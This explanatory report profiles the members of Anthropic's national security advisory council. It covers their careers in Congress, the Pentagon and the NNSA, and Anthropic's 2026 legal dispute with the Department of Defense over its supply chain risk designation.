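# The Members of Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council

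## What the council is, who sits on it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council is a group of former senators, senior officials and congressional advisers who help Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, in its work with the US government and close allies. Anthropic announced the council, which is not a government body, on 27 August 2025 with eleven members. Within six months Anthropic was in open conflict with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the second Trump administration calls the Department of War). In March 2026 the Department formally labeled the company a supply chain risk, a step that bars its products from covered military systems.

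### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic (2025) said the council would help the US government and "closely allied democracies" keep a lasting technological advantage. Members are to help the company develop high-impact uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and deepen its partnerships with public bodies. They are also to support industry standards that would encourage a "race to the top", Anthropic's phrase for competition that pushes companies toward better practice. Anthropic said it looked forward to naming more members "in the coming months".

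None of those tasks gives the council a say over which military uses Anthropic should refuse, the issue the company and the Pentagon later disagreed on. The work on standards comes closest, but it concerns standards for an industry rather than the terms of a contract.

Anthropic already had a national security business when it formed the council. In June 2025 it had released Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they refuse less often when working with classified information and better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages important to security agencies, and cybersecurity data. In July 2025 the company reached an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Claude had also come into fairly wide military use through Palantir, a data analysis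 contractor with deep ties to the Pentagon. In its report on the council's launch, Reuters described the aim as deeper ties with Washington and allied governments. It noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also talking more with governments about AI safety, but that neither had announced a national security council of its own.

### The members and the claim to be bipartisan

The eleven come from Congress, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Energy and Justice.

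| Member | Highest public office | Party or administration served |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | US senator for Missouri | Republican |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Obama and Biden administrations |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Republican |
| Christopher Fonzone | Assistant attorney general, Office of Legal Counsel | Obama and Biden administrations |
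| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Under secretary of energy and head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | First Trump administration |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Republican; first Trump administration |
| Jill M. Hruby | Under secretary of energy and head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Biden administration |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer | Democratic |
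| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity, National Security Agency | Career civil servant |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | First Trump administration |
| Jon Tester | US senator for Montana | Democratic |

Anthropic's list of council members includes Hodges and Kuiken, whom some accounts omit. Intelligence Community News reprinted the list in full in *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*.

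Anthropic called the members bipartisan, and their careers support that description. Judged by the party or administration each person served, rather than by voter registration, five members are on the Republican side (Blunt, Fontaine, Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan) and five are on the Democratic side (Cohen, Fonzone, Hruby, Kuiken and Tester). Luber, a civil servant for 38 years, is on neither side. Each side includes a former senator, a former head of the nuclear weapons agency and an adviser to a congressional leader.

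The council is balanced between the parties, and Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan served in the first Trump administration. But it has no political appointee from the second, which had been in office for seven months when Anthropic announced the council. This mattered because the company's relations with the administration were already poor. In the spring of 2025, Trump officials had complained that Anthropic was hiring people from the Biden administration, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. With five Republicans on the council, Anthropic could answer the charge that it was a Democratic company, but no member had shaped the policies of the officials it now had to deal with.

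The additional members have not appeared. Anthropic's page still mentioned eleven people in September 2026, and no known announcement since the launch reports anyone joining or leaving. The page alone is weak evidence, since companies seldom revise a dated announcement when an adviser leaves quietly. Information about the members' other jobs goes out of date sooner, and the announcement lists those jobs as of August 2025.

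### Powers, pay and output

Anthropic has named the council's members and described their tasks in general terms. In its public descriptions of the council, it does not say whether members receive pay or shares, how long they serve, how often they meet, what rules govern conflicts of interest, or whether the company must respond to their advice. There are no known reports or recommendations under the council's name.

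Anthropic's *Policy* page, which dates from 2026, still describes the company as working "alongside" the council and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to "stress test" how advanced AI will continue to shape national security. It credits "these relationships" with helping the company quickly disrupt an AI-run cyber espionage campaign in late 2025. It does not separate the council's part from anyone else's, so the claim is weak evidence of what the council's eleven members have done.

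The council's role is probably only advisory. Formal power over the company lies elsewhere, partly with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. Fontaine sits on both the council and the Trust.

Some observers doubted from the start that the council's main purpose was to give advice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* treated it as the company's way of "locking in its place" in a sector with a great deal of money and high demand for computing power. Two of the council's three official tasks fit that reading, since finding new uses for Anthropic's AI in government agencies and strengthening the company's partnerships with them both resemble sales work.

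Anthropic does have such a department. An undated Anthropic job advertisement, *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)*, sought someone to lead a sales team for the Department and the intelligence agencies, win new business there and "own overall national security revenue targets". The advertisement confirms that the company pursued this market with quotas and forecasts, but it also shows that selling was the job of paid staff, so the council may do something else. The council's stated purpose and the commercial one are compatible, since a company that believes democracies need its technology will also want to sell it to them. No public record of the council's work shows how much it serves each purpose.

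Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published on the day the company's shares began trading, makes a later and different criticism. It argues that the national security establishment did not have to buy its way into Anthropic because it already had a seat. The article's case rests mainly on Fontaine and his place on the Trust, which is a better target than the council for an argument about who holds power in the company.

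### The dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human oversight. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

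The Department held that it, not a supplier, should decide how to use the technology within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the Department set the terms. In a statement before the designation, Anthropic said its "strong preference" was to keep serving the Department with the two safeguards in place, and it offered to help with a smooth transition to another provider if the Department decided otherwise.

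On 27 February Hegseth publicly ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The Department also canceled its contracts with Anthropic and forbade other contractors to use it as a subcontractor. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

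These events are relevant to the suspicion that Anthropic formed the council to win government business. A company that cared only about Pentagon revenue would have signed, but Anthropic gave up its contracts there and later told the court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The refusal is evidence of the company's priorities in February 2026, but it doesn't establish why Anthropic formed the council in August 2025, when it could still expect to have both the contracts and the limits.

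The Department's action rested on more than one procurement law, and on 9 March Anthropic filed two cases, one in the federal district court for Northern California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that the designation was a pretext for punishing it, and that the Department had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, skipped required procedures and gone beyond what the law allowed. Anthropic also argued that the Department had contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

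A central issue was whether the government could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the D.C. Circuit hearing on 19 May, Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, said a government that distrusted the company's model could stop doing business with it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. Sharon Swingle, for the government, answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly. The need for speed is a reason to remove Claude from military systems at once, but it is harder to see why it required a label that also affects the company's dealings with other contractors, which was the harm Dunbar emphasized.

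Anthropic won in California. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government's measures. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", relying partly on the Department's own records, which listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. In August she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal.

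The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 8 April, refusing to suspend the designation while the case ran. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of how the military obtains AI in wartime. They did agree to hear the case quickly. According to Axios, the split between the courts meant that Anthropic could keep its contracts with other agencies but could not enter new defense contracts.

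In its final ruling on 25 September, the panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the supply chain law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Department said that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies.

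On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the designation stands until the court acts.

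### Whether any member took a public side

The dispute drew in many people with careers like those of the council's members. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) found that the amicus briefs in the California case, which outsiders file to advise the court, overwhelmingly favored Anthropic. Nearly two dozen former senior military figures and service secretaries warned that the designation could damage the partnerships through which the armed forces get new technology. Microsoft, a large defense contractor, asked for a pause and a negotiated settlement. A group of civil rights organizations backed neither party, arguing that the collaboration between the Pentagon and Anthropic was itself unlawful. In Washington, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief for the Department.

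None of the eleven council members appears among the named signers. The clearest case is a 5 March letter to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) prints with all its signatures. Its 35 signers call the use of the supply chain power against an American company "a category error" and ask Congress to write the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons itself. They include Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, two former secretaries of the Navy, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

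It is less clear whether any council members signed the court briefs. The D.C. Circuit docket lists none of the eleven as a party, individual signer or lawyer, but it lists several briefs under collective titles. One is from "Former Senior National Security Government Officials", a description that would fit most of the council, and argues that the designation was a pretext and an unconstitutional punishment. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) identifies eight of its signers, including John Bellinger and Peter Keisler, none of whom is on the council. These eight are only the signers who belong to the society, so a council member could be among the others. Council members could also have signed the October briefs in favor of a rehearing, which Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* attributes to former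 CIA director Leon Panetta, Catholic theologians and another group of former security officials.

The absence of an Anthropic adviser's signature from a brief is poor evidence of their opinion. They might not sign because their tie to Anthropic would weaken the brief, because another employer does business with the Pentagon, or because they agree with the Pentagon.

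## Members from Congress: Roy Blunt, Jon Tester, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken

Four members of the council are best known for their work in Congress. Roy Blunt and Jon Tester were senators, one from each party, and Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken advised party leaders on national security. Kuiken has by far the longest record on AI. Blunt wrote a bill about one use of it, Hodges has dealt with it mainly as a member of the US-China Commission, and Tester is better known for his work on defense budgets than on technology policy. All four know how Congress funds and oversees the security agencies, which is useful to Anthropic because it sells to those agencies.

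### Roy Blunt

Blunt, a Republican, represented Missouri in the House of Representatives from 1997 to 2011 and then in the Senate until January 2023. He sat on the Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies and authorizes their budgets. He also chaired the Republican Policy Committee, a party office that researches issues for Republican senators.

Blunt's clearest position on AI dates from March 2019, when he and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced a bill on facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Blunt said the country needed "guardrails" so that companies would use the technology responsibly as it developed (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Blunt Introduce Bipartisan Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act*, 2019). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised the two senators for starting "an important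 conversation" but did not endorse the bill's text.

The bill would have required companies to get people's consent before using facial recognition to identify or track them. According to a summary of its sections from Senator Brian Schatz's office, *Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019* (2019), companies would have had to explain what they wanted the data for, how long they would keep it and how people could have it deleted. They could not have refused service to someone who withheld consent unless the service needed facial recognition to work. They would have needed separate consent to use the data for a new purpose or share it with an unaffiliated company.

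Two other provisions resemble ideas that later became common in debates about AI. A human would have had to review any final decision that could foreseeably cause harm, and companies offering facial recognition online would have had to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have enforced the law, and states could have passed stronger laws.

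The exemptions were large. A shop could have scanned faces without consent to catch shoplifters, but would still have had to give notice. The bill did not apply to federal, state or local government, the police, or the national security and intelligence agencies. It is good evidence that Blunt was willing to regulate companies' use of AI, but it doesn't indicate his views on government surveillance, one of the two issues on which Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 14 March 2019, and LegiScan's *Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019* (2019) lists no later action.

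After leaving the Senate, Blunt joined HB Strategies, the lobbying and consulting affiliate of the law firm Husch Blackwell, where he chairs the Leadership Strategies practice. When Anthropic announced the council, he was also on the boards of Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company, and Nightwing, which sells cybersecurity and intelligence services to the government. His role at Nightwing gives him an interest in a market on which he advises Anthropic. He has also chaired the advisory board of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images.

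### Jon Tester

Tester, a Democrat and a farmer, was a senator for Montana from 2007 until January 2025, having lost the 2024 election. From 2021 he chaired the Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense, which gave him more direct influence over what the Pentagon could buy than any other council member had in Congress.

Congress handles military spending in two steps. The armed services committees write an annual law that authorizes programs and sets policy. The appropriations committees then decide how much money each program gets, and the defense subcommittee drafts the spending bill. The subcommittee can use the bill to increase or cut the money for an AI program, require the Defense Department to report on it, or forbid the Department to spend money on a particular purpose. Congress could use such a ban to impose on the Pentagon the kind of limits on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance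 that Anthropic tried to secure by contract.

According to the biography that Intelligence Community News reprinted, Tester oversaw $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. That is roughly one year's defense appropriations bill, which came to about $798 billion for 2023 and $825 billion for 2024. Tester led the work on the Senate's version, but the full committee, both chambers and the president had to approve the final bill, and much of the money went to pay, fuel and maintenance, which no chairman could easily cut or redirect.

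By August 2025 Tester was a fellow at the University of Chicago's Institute of Politics and a political analyst for MSNBC. His biography in the announcement does not mention AI, and he has no prominent record on the subject as a senator or commentator. He knows from his years on the subcommittee how the Pentagon pays for technology, but that experience does not indicate whether he thinks a supplier should be able to limit how that technology is used.

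### Josh Hodges

Hodges has worked mainly on Latin America and China's influence there, and more recently on biosecurity. During the first Trump administration he was senior director for Western Hemisphere affairs at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. According to his official biography, USCC's *Joshua Hodges*, he led efforts there to expose and resist Chinese activity in the Americas and to reduce the region's dependence on Chinese finance. He also held senior posts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which two other council members have run.

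In the Congress that sat from 2023 to early 2025, Hodges was national security adviser to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. The Speaker strongly influences which bills reach a vote, so his adviser helps decide which foreign policy measures advance and in what form. Hodges's biography lists the main issues of that period as Russian aggression, competition with China, the southern border and support for Israel.

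On 14 May 2025 the US-China Commission announced that Johnson had appointed Hodges to it. USCC's *Josh Hodges, Chris Slevin Appointed to U.S.-China Commission* (2025) lists Hodges as senior director of corporate affairs at VEON, a multinational telecommunications company, and adviser to its chair. He still had that job when Anthropic named him to the council three months later. His current biography no longer mentions VEON and describes him as a partner at Ridgeline Advocacy Group, where he advises companies and investors on government strategy and crisis communications, and as a visiting fellow in biosecurity at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University.

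Hodges has no prominent individual record on AI. His listed public appearances as a commissioner covered biotechnology, supply chains and the effects of Chinese conduct on older Americans, apart from a joint interview with Kuiken about the commission itself. He shares responsibility for the commission's advice on AI since 2025, but 12 people produced that advice, so it is weak evidence of his own views.

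### Mike Kuiken

Kuiken worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years. He spent more than a decade on the Armed Services Committee staff, starting under the Democratic senator Carl Levin, and then became national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, who was majority leader from 2021 to 2025. For over seven years Kuiken also staffed the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders and heads of the intelligence committees whom the executive branch briefs on its most secret operations.

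Kuiken's best-known work in the Senate was on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for making semiconductors in the United States and for related research. Accounts of his role differ slightly. An early biography, USCC's *Commission Member* (2024), credits him with leading the campaign that wrote, negotiated and passed the law. The current one, USCC's *Michael Kuiken*, describes him as the architect of the legislative strategy. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with the newsletter and podcast, Kuiken said that Schumer and the Republican senator Todd Young created the legislation. These accounts are compatible, since senators sponsor bills and their aides do much of the work, but the two that give Kuiken more credit are biographies of a kind that subjects usually supply themselves.

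The law grew out of the Endless Frontier Act, an earlier proposal for $100 billion of public investment in innovation. Kuiken recalled that when he and others brought up supply chains in 2018 and 2019, companies pushed back hard because they did not want to share information about their suppliers. He thinks the government has never taken a comprehensive approach to supply chains, although it may track sensitive materials for particular defense systems.

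Kuiken's current biography also credits him with a "key role" in setting up the Senate's AI Insight Forums. Schumer and three other senators held these nine closed meetings in the autumn of 2023, inviting company executives, researchers, trade unions and civil rights groups to explain AI to their colleagues. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but not to a comprehensive law on AI. They were the most direct experience of AI policy that any of these four members had while working in Congress.

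Since leaving the Senate, Kuiken has been a visiting fellow at Hoover and an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to study technological competition with China. He also runs Silver Valley Strategies, through which he advises founders, chief executives and investors on geopolitics and government. He sits on the board of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for military suppliers. Schumer appointed him to the US-China Commission, where he has been vice chair for the 2026 report. His most important statements on AI come from his work there.

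### The commission and its "Manhattan Project" for AI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating normal trade relations with China. Each party's leader in each chamber chooses three of the 12 commissioners. The commission holds public hearings, studies how trade with China affects national security, and sends Congress a report every year. It can influence Congress, but Congress is free to ignore its recommendations.

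USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in every area of thought and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

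The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It did not ask for a government laboratory, so the plan was less like the original Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

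All 12 commissioners, including Kuiken, approved the report. Hodges did not join the commission until six months later. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, and he said in the ChinaTalk interview that two of them, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, had worked on it with him. Helberg was then also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the Pentagon contractor.

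On the day the report came out, a freelance journalist argued in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* that the commission was promoting such a race on "threadbare evidence". Kuiken's defense of the recommendation does not depend on evidence that China was ahead or even close. When Axios asked him about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just surprised the American industry, he said the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that the country had fallen behind.

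This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, because a late discovery could be very damaging, but it is a weaker argument for a race. The same uncertainty would justify better intelligence on Chinese AI or tighter controls on chips, and an open American race could push China into the program that Kuiken feared.

Axios also asked whether humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them. His first answer was about which government should have AGI, but Axios had asked whether humans could control it. If they can't, building it first offers no protection. The recommendation also set no safety conditions for the companies that would receive its money, contracts and priority for supplies.

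Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, told Kuiken that the proposal had not needed the government after all, because private investors had spent trillions of dollars on the same goal. Kuiken said the commission had been "way ahead of the curve".

### Chips, data and Chinese models

In November 2025 the commission turned from building AI to keeping advanced chips out of China. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends requiring American companies to rent out cloud access to chips above a certain level of performance instead of exporting them. Companies would have to check who their customers were and report suspected military use or spying. Chips under export control would also carry tracking technology so that officials could detect smuggling. Renting lets a company cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which it can't do once the chip is in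 China.

The commission also wanted to merge the export control and sanctions offices, which are spread across several departments, into one body. Kuiken said on ChinaTalk that middle-ranking officials now make many of these decisions, which often "languish" before they reach anyone senior. He wanted the new body to be part of the intelligence community, where analysts would work on its needs, because an agency that merely has access to intelligence gets answers only when it asks. Another recommendation, on competition in advanced technology, is classified. When Schneider asked whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex.

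USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists Hodges and Kuiken among the commissioners who approved the full report. By then both had been on Anthropic's council for nearly three months.

In 2026 Kuiken spoke more about data. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Shanghai news site's account of a Reuters story, describes an August report from the commission. The report warned that American AI companies had nearly exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from factories, businesses and the physical world that nobody can gather from websites. Such data could help China train robots for commercial and military use. Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation.

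He had just led the commission's first visit to China in seven years. The USCC announcement on the trip quotes him as saying that some leading Chinese technology companies would not meet the group and "that is itself a data point". Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology whom the Shanghai site quotes, attributed the refusals to Beijing, which he said regards the commission as a participant in American policy and so would see risk and little benefit in letting executives speak to it frankly.

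The commission's latest report, published on 18 November 2026, makes 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, describes two that directly affect the AI business. One concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited permits before Americans use them in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. The other would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that their sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

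*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper from March, helps explain the concern about open models. It found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. Wide use helps them improve the models, which attracts more users. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

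### Outside roles and lobbying

Anthropic could gain from both of the 2026 recommendations. It sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, and it needs many of the chips that exporters would have to reserve for American use. Two of the 12 commissioners therefore advise Congress on matters that affect a company they also advise. The 2024 proposal, which would have sent public money to leading AI companies, is less of a problem because Kuiken made it nine months before Anthropic announced the council, and there is no known evidence that he had any tie to the company at the time.

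There is also no evidence that the Anthropic role changed anyone's position. The commission favored strict controls on technology exports to China long before the council existed, and Kuiken had promoted American semiconductor production since his time in the Senate. Commissioners also normally hold outside jobs. Leland Miller, for example, runs China Beige Book, a firm that sells data on the Chinese economy.

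Hodges's and Kuiken's commission biographies disclose that they are current members of the Anthropic council. This allows Congress to take the connection into account, but neither biography indicates whether the commission's ethics rules require members to step aside when the commission discusses AI, whether either man has done so, or whether Anthropic pays them.

Lobbying raises a similar issue, since Blunt, Hodges and Kuiken all work for firms that help companies deal with government. Anthropic's announcement does not mention any business between the company and HB Strategies, and the biographies of Hodges and Kuiken name no clients. Federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients every quarter, so those reports can show whether a firm lobbies for Anthropic. They may not show whether a firm advises Anthropic, because people who only advise a company on how to approach officials usually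 do not have to register.

Former senators are also banned from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave office. Blunt's ban ended in January 2025, before he joined the council, and Tester's lasts until January 2027. Until then, Tester may advise Anthropic on how appropriators think, but he may not ask his former colleagues for anything on its behalf. The council's overlap with the commission may soon shrink, since Hodges's term there expires on 31 December 2026, a year before Kuiken's.

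## Members from the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency: Patrick Shanahan, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby

Patrick Shanahan, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby have managed the kind of agencies that the council's congressional members funded and oversaw. As deputy secretary of defense, Shanahan ordered the Pentagon to create its first central office for AI. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby each led the NNSA, which began testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024, under Hruby. The NNSA later helped Anthropic build a safeguard, but the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

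### Patrick Shanahan

Shanahan joined Boeing in 1986 and stayed for three decades. He ran its missile defense business and the 787 airliner program, and his last role was senior vice president for supply chain and operations. In July 2017 the Senate voted 92 to 7 to confirm him as deputy secretary of defense, the official who handles much of the Pentagon's daily management. He became acting secretary on 1 January 2019, after Jim Mattis resigned. Trump planned to nominate him for the permanent post, but Shanahan withdrew in June amid press coverage of past violent incidents in his family.

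In March 2019, while Shanahan was acting secretary of defense, the Defense Department's inspector general began investigating complaints that he had promoted Boeing, where he had worked for years, in meetings and disparaged its competitors, particularly Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter. The inspector general reported in April that the evidence did not support the allegations. Shanahan had kept to an ethics agreement that barred him from matters involving Boeing, and his criticisms of the F-35 program resembled those of other senior officials.

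Spirit AeroSystems (2023), which makes fuselages for Boeing's 737, named Shanahan its interim chief executive in October 2023. He still ran the company when Anthropic announced the council. Boeing (2025) completed its purchase of Spirit on 8 December 2025, and Shanahan's job ended that month. CAE's *The Honourable Patrick M. Shanahan* now lists his occupation as "Corporate Director", meaning that he sits on company boards, including that of CAE itself, a Canadian maker of flight simulators and military training systems. CAE (2026) reports that its shareholders re-elected him in August 2026 with almost 99% of the vote.

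Shanahan is also a director of Leidos, an American government contractor with revenue of $17.2 billion in 2025. Leidos' *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the company as the largest provider of technology services to government. Its *Governance overview* lists him on the board's technology and information security committee. He therefore advises an AI company that the Pentagon has excluded while helping oversee a contractor that must follow that exclusion in its military work. There is no known evidence that the two roles have conflicted. But an official in that position would have had an ethics agreement like the one that covered Shanahan and Boeing, and Anthropic has published no such rules for the council.

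### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's first AI strategy

On 27 June 2018 Shanahan signed a memorandum ordering the Department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The law firm Covington (2018) quotes the center's "overarching goal of accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities". The center was also meant to expand the use of AI across the Department and coordinate work that the armed services had been doing separately.

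It would do this partly by providing every service with shared data, reusable software, technical standards and expert staff. It would also oversee the larger AI projects. Those under $15 million stayed with the service or agency that ran them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The Pentagon wanted the first major projects to start within 90 days. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the center would take over Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google had just decided to leave Maven after employee protests. Most of the project later went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency instead. The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven in 2026.

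Leidos and CAE both credit Shanahan with establishing the center, and the Department of Defense confirmed in testimony to Congress in March 2019 that he had directed Deasy to create it. GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, recommended a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research. Shanahan later gave the idea formal authority and a place in the Pentagon's hierarchy.

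Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the center's first director, had led Project Maven and is not related to the council member. Their shared surname makes it easy to confuse their statements. The general gave the Senate testimony on military AI in March 2019 (Shanahan, 2019).

The Department sent its first AI strategy to Congress in June 2018. The full text was classified, but the Department published a summary in February 2019, while Patrick Shanahan was acting secretary. It had five aims:

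- put AI to use in important missions
- build a common base of data and tools
- train and recruit a skilled workforce
- work with companies, universities and allies
- lead in military ethics and AI safety

On ethics, the Department promised to consult outside experts and write principles for using AI lawfully. It also promised to fund research into making AI systems more reliable and easier to explain, and to look for ways AI could reduce civilian casualties. These plans did not prohibit any particular use of AI. The Department adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, when Mark Esper was secretary.

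The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment, a separate 2012 directive, required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, so it left the Department more freedom than Anthropic's terms did in 2026. Shanahan worked under this rule but did not write it. His record is good evidence that he wanted the military to adopt AI quickly and in an organized way, but it offers little evidence of his views on a supplier's right to impose limits, which was not at issue when the Pentagon wrote the strategy.

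The center that Shanahan created lasted less than four years as a separate organization. In 2022 the Department merged it with several data and software teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office made the July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, along with similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later the Department placed the office under Emil Michael, who would become one of the main officials opposing Anthropic in its dispute with the Department, which later excluded the company.

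### The NNSA and its two former heads

The NNSA is a partly independent agency within the Department of Energy. It maintains the country's nuclear warheads, supplies reactors for Navy ships, helps other countries secure nuclear material and prepares to respond to nuclear terrorism. It also oversees the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which are run by contractors. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so the laboratories judge the condition of the warheads through smaller experiments and computer simulation. The agency therefore has some of the world's most powerful computers. It also has the classified knowledge needed to recognize when a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous.

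Gordon-Hagerty trained in health physics, the study of how to protect people from radiation, and worked at Livermore early in her career. She later directed the Energy Department's emergency response office and worked on counterterrorism at the White House under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. She took over the NNSA in February 2018 and resigned in November 2020 after disagreeing with the energy secretary, Dan Brouillette, over its budget. James Inhofe, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said Brouillette had effectively forced her out.

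Soon afterward the Pentagon appointed her to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defense about four times a year. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Appoints Ex-NNSA Administrator Gordon-Hagerty to Advisory Board* noted that the seat might give her an official channel to the incoming Biden administration. The new secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the board's members in February 2021 while he reviewed the Pentagon's advisory bodies. By August 2025 she was chief executive of Wolverine Global.

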